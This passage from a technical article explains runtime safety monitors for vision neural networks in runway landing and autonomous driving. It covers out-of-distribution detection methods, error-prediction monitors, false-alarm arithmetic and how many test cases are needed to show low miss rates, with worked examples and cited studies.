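Together the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the 9.7% they achieved. This is because the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were little better than random at picking out the network's errors. The network was wrong on 21% or 22% of the images they rejected (last column of the table), compared with 20.2% of all images, a difference that could be due to chance. The out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better, as the network was wrong about twice as often on the images it rejected as on images overall. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7%.

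Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. The figures also suggest that the cone poorly predicts where this network fails, at least for the positions in the test set.

### Blur, fog and noise

In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not react, because the position data stayed the same.

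| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Errors caught by out-of-model-scope monitor | Correct results rejected by out-of-distribution monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 27% | 94% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% | 22% |

The out-of-distribution monitor worked very well on heavy noise, which ruined most of the network's results. In heavy fog it caught nearly all the errors but also rejected nearly all the correct results. It rejected 19% of images with medium frosted blur, the same share as for ordinary images, although the blur almost doubled the network's error rate. The monitor's four whole-image averages evidently don't capture every kind of damage.

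The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors in heavy noise. One likely reason is that it examines only runways the network has detected. If noise makes the network detect nothing, the monitor has no values to check.

### Calculating how unfamiliar an image is

Many detectors measure unfamiliarity inside the network instead of in the picture. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and images that it processes in a similar way get similar lists. The simplest **feature distance** takes four steps:

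1. Run the training images through the network and store their features.
2. Calculate the average of each feature, $\mu_i$.
3. For a new image with features $z_i$, calculate $d = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\mu_i)^2}$.
4. Reject the image if $d$ is above a threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of familiar images kept out of training.

Real networks have hundreds of features or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If three training images have the features (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), their average is (3, 2), and the images are between 1.4 and 2 away from it. A new image at (6, 6) is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ away from the average, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would reject it.

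Measuring distance from the average can fail when the training data form separate groups. If daytime images cluster around (0, 0) and night images around (10, 0), a strange image at (5, 0) lies at the average. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the closest training images.

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025) is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, done with Volvo Cars. It tested feature distance on a detector for cars, pedestrians and other objects in simulated streets. Images from one town in the training data had distances of about 180 to 200. Images from other simulated towns ranged from 220 to 260, and irrelevant pictures, such as those of animals, from 260 to 280. Chen and Wang suggest a threshold of about 240.

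The distances separate animals from streets well, but the threshold is less convincing. Chen and Wang tested it on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the rejected images raised the average overlap between detected and true objects by 24.6%, but only from 0.028 to 0.035 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the detector was failing almost completely on the accepted images too. A lower threshold would reject more of these, but also more clean images of other towns, which can have the same distances. The detector probably handled those clean images well, because the towns were apparently in its training data.

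A **confidence score** uses the network's output. A classifier gives each possible label a number $z_k$ and converts these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The score is the largest probability the network gives any class. Outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for "car", "lorry" and "bus" give 94% for "car", while outputs of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give 40%. A threshold of 70% would accept the first image and reject the second. A **reconstruction score** uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image. This assumes that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

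In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that feature distance and confidence don't really measure unfamiliarity, because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own labels. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats. When they showed it dogs, a feature-distance score ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

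Confidence-based detectors have a different weakness, which is that confidence doesn't reliably show whether an image is familiar. Confidence is low for a picture of both a car and a lorry, because the picture is ambiguous even though it is familiar. It can be high for an unfamiliar object that shares features with a car. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

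### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in three parts that even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar image would not catch every error.

First, the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is arbitrary. As a set of small photographs was gradually brightened, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but it isn't obvious at which step the photographs became unfamiliar. Second, networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly, so rejecting them all discards correct results. Third, networks make mistakes on familiar images, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss those mistakes.

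To test this, they combined familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones and ran each combination on two networks. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no label for, so that every answer was wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

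The 7% would be much higher in ordinary use, because unfamiliar images are rarer there than in the tests. For example, a network might be wrong on 6% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then catch 94% of the network's errors if half the images were unfamiliar, but only 14% if 1% were.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The one that caught the largest share of errors, a relative of the landing study's out-of-model-scope monitor, did not stand out as much at recognising unfamiliar images, which is the usual benchmark. A designer who relied on that benchmark could therefore pick the wrong monitor, so Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors by the errors they catch. Leaving misclassified training images out of the reference data for the monitor that caught the most errors raised its share from 75% to 77%, with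 almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues adopted the same method.

### When nobody can check the answer

The main reply to Guérin is that researchers can score errors only where they know the right answers, which they do for a test set but not for a kind of haze that no test included. The landing network found most runways in heavy fog, which disproves the stronger claim in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. But the team knows this only because it added the fog to images with known runway positions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* argues more carefully that safety claims hold only for the conditions they were based on. Outside those conditions the network may still be right, but there is no evidence for trusting it.

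Dario and colleagues defend their cautious monitor in a similar way. They accept that it rejects many correct results on corrupted images, since such images are rare. That argument is reasonable for heavy fog, but the monitor also rejected 19% of the correct results on ordinary images.

Monitors trained to predict errors also work less well in unfamiliar conditions. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on photographs in which a person detector had missed someone. The person detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. Each monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the person detector had found everyone. In the accepted photographs, the share of people found rose to only about 65% with three unfamiliarity detectors, but to 84.5% with the new monitor. This strongly supports Guérin. But on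 drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unfamiliar material, where the person detector most needed monitoring, the share averaged 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour detector.

A landing aircraft can sometimes check its vision system's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each location. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. The corners supply eight coordinates and the fit has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing whether the detected and calculated corners agree. If the estimated uncertainties are right, the sum of the squared mismatches, each divided by its variance, should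 exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time.

In the test, the researchers moved the runway's far end 184 m closer, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. It can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from another possible position, the fit is perfect but the estimated position is wrong. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a bound on the position error that holds even if the check has missed a fault. If this bound exceeds the largest tolerable error, the aircraft has to use other instruments. The bound covers only the kinds of fault in their model, so an unfamiliarity detector could still help with other faults.

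### From single images to accidents

A monitor can catch wrong outputs without preventing accidents. In their general form, the three measures from Guerin and colleagues compare the whole system's safety and progress with and without the monitor. The researchers tested this on a simulated car in 53 simulations with corrupted camera images. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car made an emergency stop if the monitor raised an alarm.

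| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first measure, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. Each emergency stop ended the run, so a single false alarm lost all the remaining driving time. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, but the example shows how misleading a low error rate per image can be.

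A monitor can also use several images before it decides. *TRIM* (2026) reports that tracking a lidar detector's internal values over time predicted missed objects better than a similar monitor that examined one frame at a time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rare exits from the operational domain cause the same problem as rare dirt on a lens: even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a car is outside its domain for one minute in 1,000. Its monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, there are 100 minutes outside the domain, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 minutes. The share of alarms that are real is

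$$\frac{99}{99+999} \approx 9\%.$$

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share, but cutting false alarms to one minute in 1,000 would raise it to about 50%.

For the same reason, the landing results look better than they would in service. In the test, the network was wrong on 38% of the images that the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected. If the network were wrong on only 1% of all images and the monitor otherwise performed the same, the network would be wrong on only about 2% of the rejected images.

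A false alarm rate of 1% per minute is also hard to achieve. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a monitor for developing conflicts with other road users and counted two false alarms in 5.86 minutes of ordinary driving, or 0.34 a minute. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 1.2 a minute, but even the low end is four times the rate in the example.

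### How many exits a test needs

To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits, a tester needs many independent exits. A monitor that misses exactly 1% will catch $n$ exits in a row with probability $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 exits without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the tester needs 473 exits in total, with no other miss.

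Published tests are often much smaller. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 failures of a perception system (93.5%), but with so few failures tested, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%. The monitor also raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which the paper correctly takes to mean a false alarm rate of at most 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario lasted a minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour, though the paper calls the result strong evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) evaluated two monitors only qualitatively and did not yet test the automatic switch to a fallback.

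If a car spends one minute in 1,000 outside its domain and each exit lasts five minutes, it leaves the domain once every 83 hours, so collecting 300 exits on the road takes 25,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars could drive that in about a day, but if a hundred of them enter the same fog bank, their exits count as closer to one independent exit than to a hundred.

Exits also have different causes. A monitor that recognises 300 fog banks may never have been exposed to a dust storm. If dust causes 1% of exits, collecting 300 dust exits takes 2.5 million hours, and a software update may make the old results out of date. Li and colleagues point out that in driving, unfamiliar cases are different each time, so nobody can list them all beforehand. The tester also needs a record of the exits from a source other than the monitor.

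Simulation can provide 300 exits from the operational domain in an afternoon, including ones too dangerous to stage. If the monitor misses one, that is useful evidence, because engineers can look for the cause and check whether it occurs on real images. A long run without a miss is weaker evidence because it applies only to conditions like those simulated. The landing study covered a narrow range of conditions. Its 33,180 corrupted images all come from the same 2,212 pictures of 79 runways, so they are far from independent. The team also left out LARD's real footage because they had trained the network only on synthetic images.

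Evaluators should therefore count simulated exits as evidence, but separately from real ones, and give them more weight where engineers have compared the simulated sensor data with recordings from the same conditions. If a monitor caught all of 3,000 independent simulated exits, evaluators could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of exits in the simulator. If it also caught all of 30 real exits, they could conclude from those alone, with the same confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 10% of real exits.
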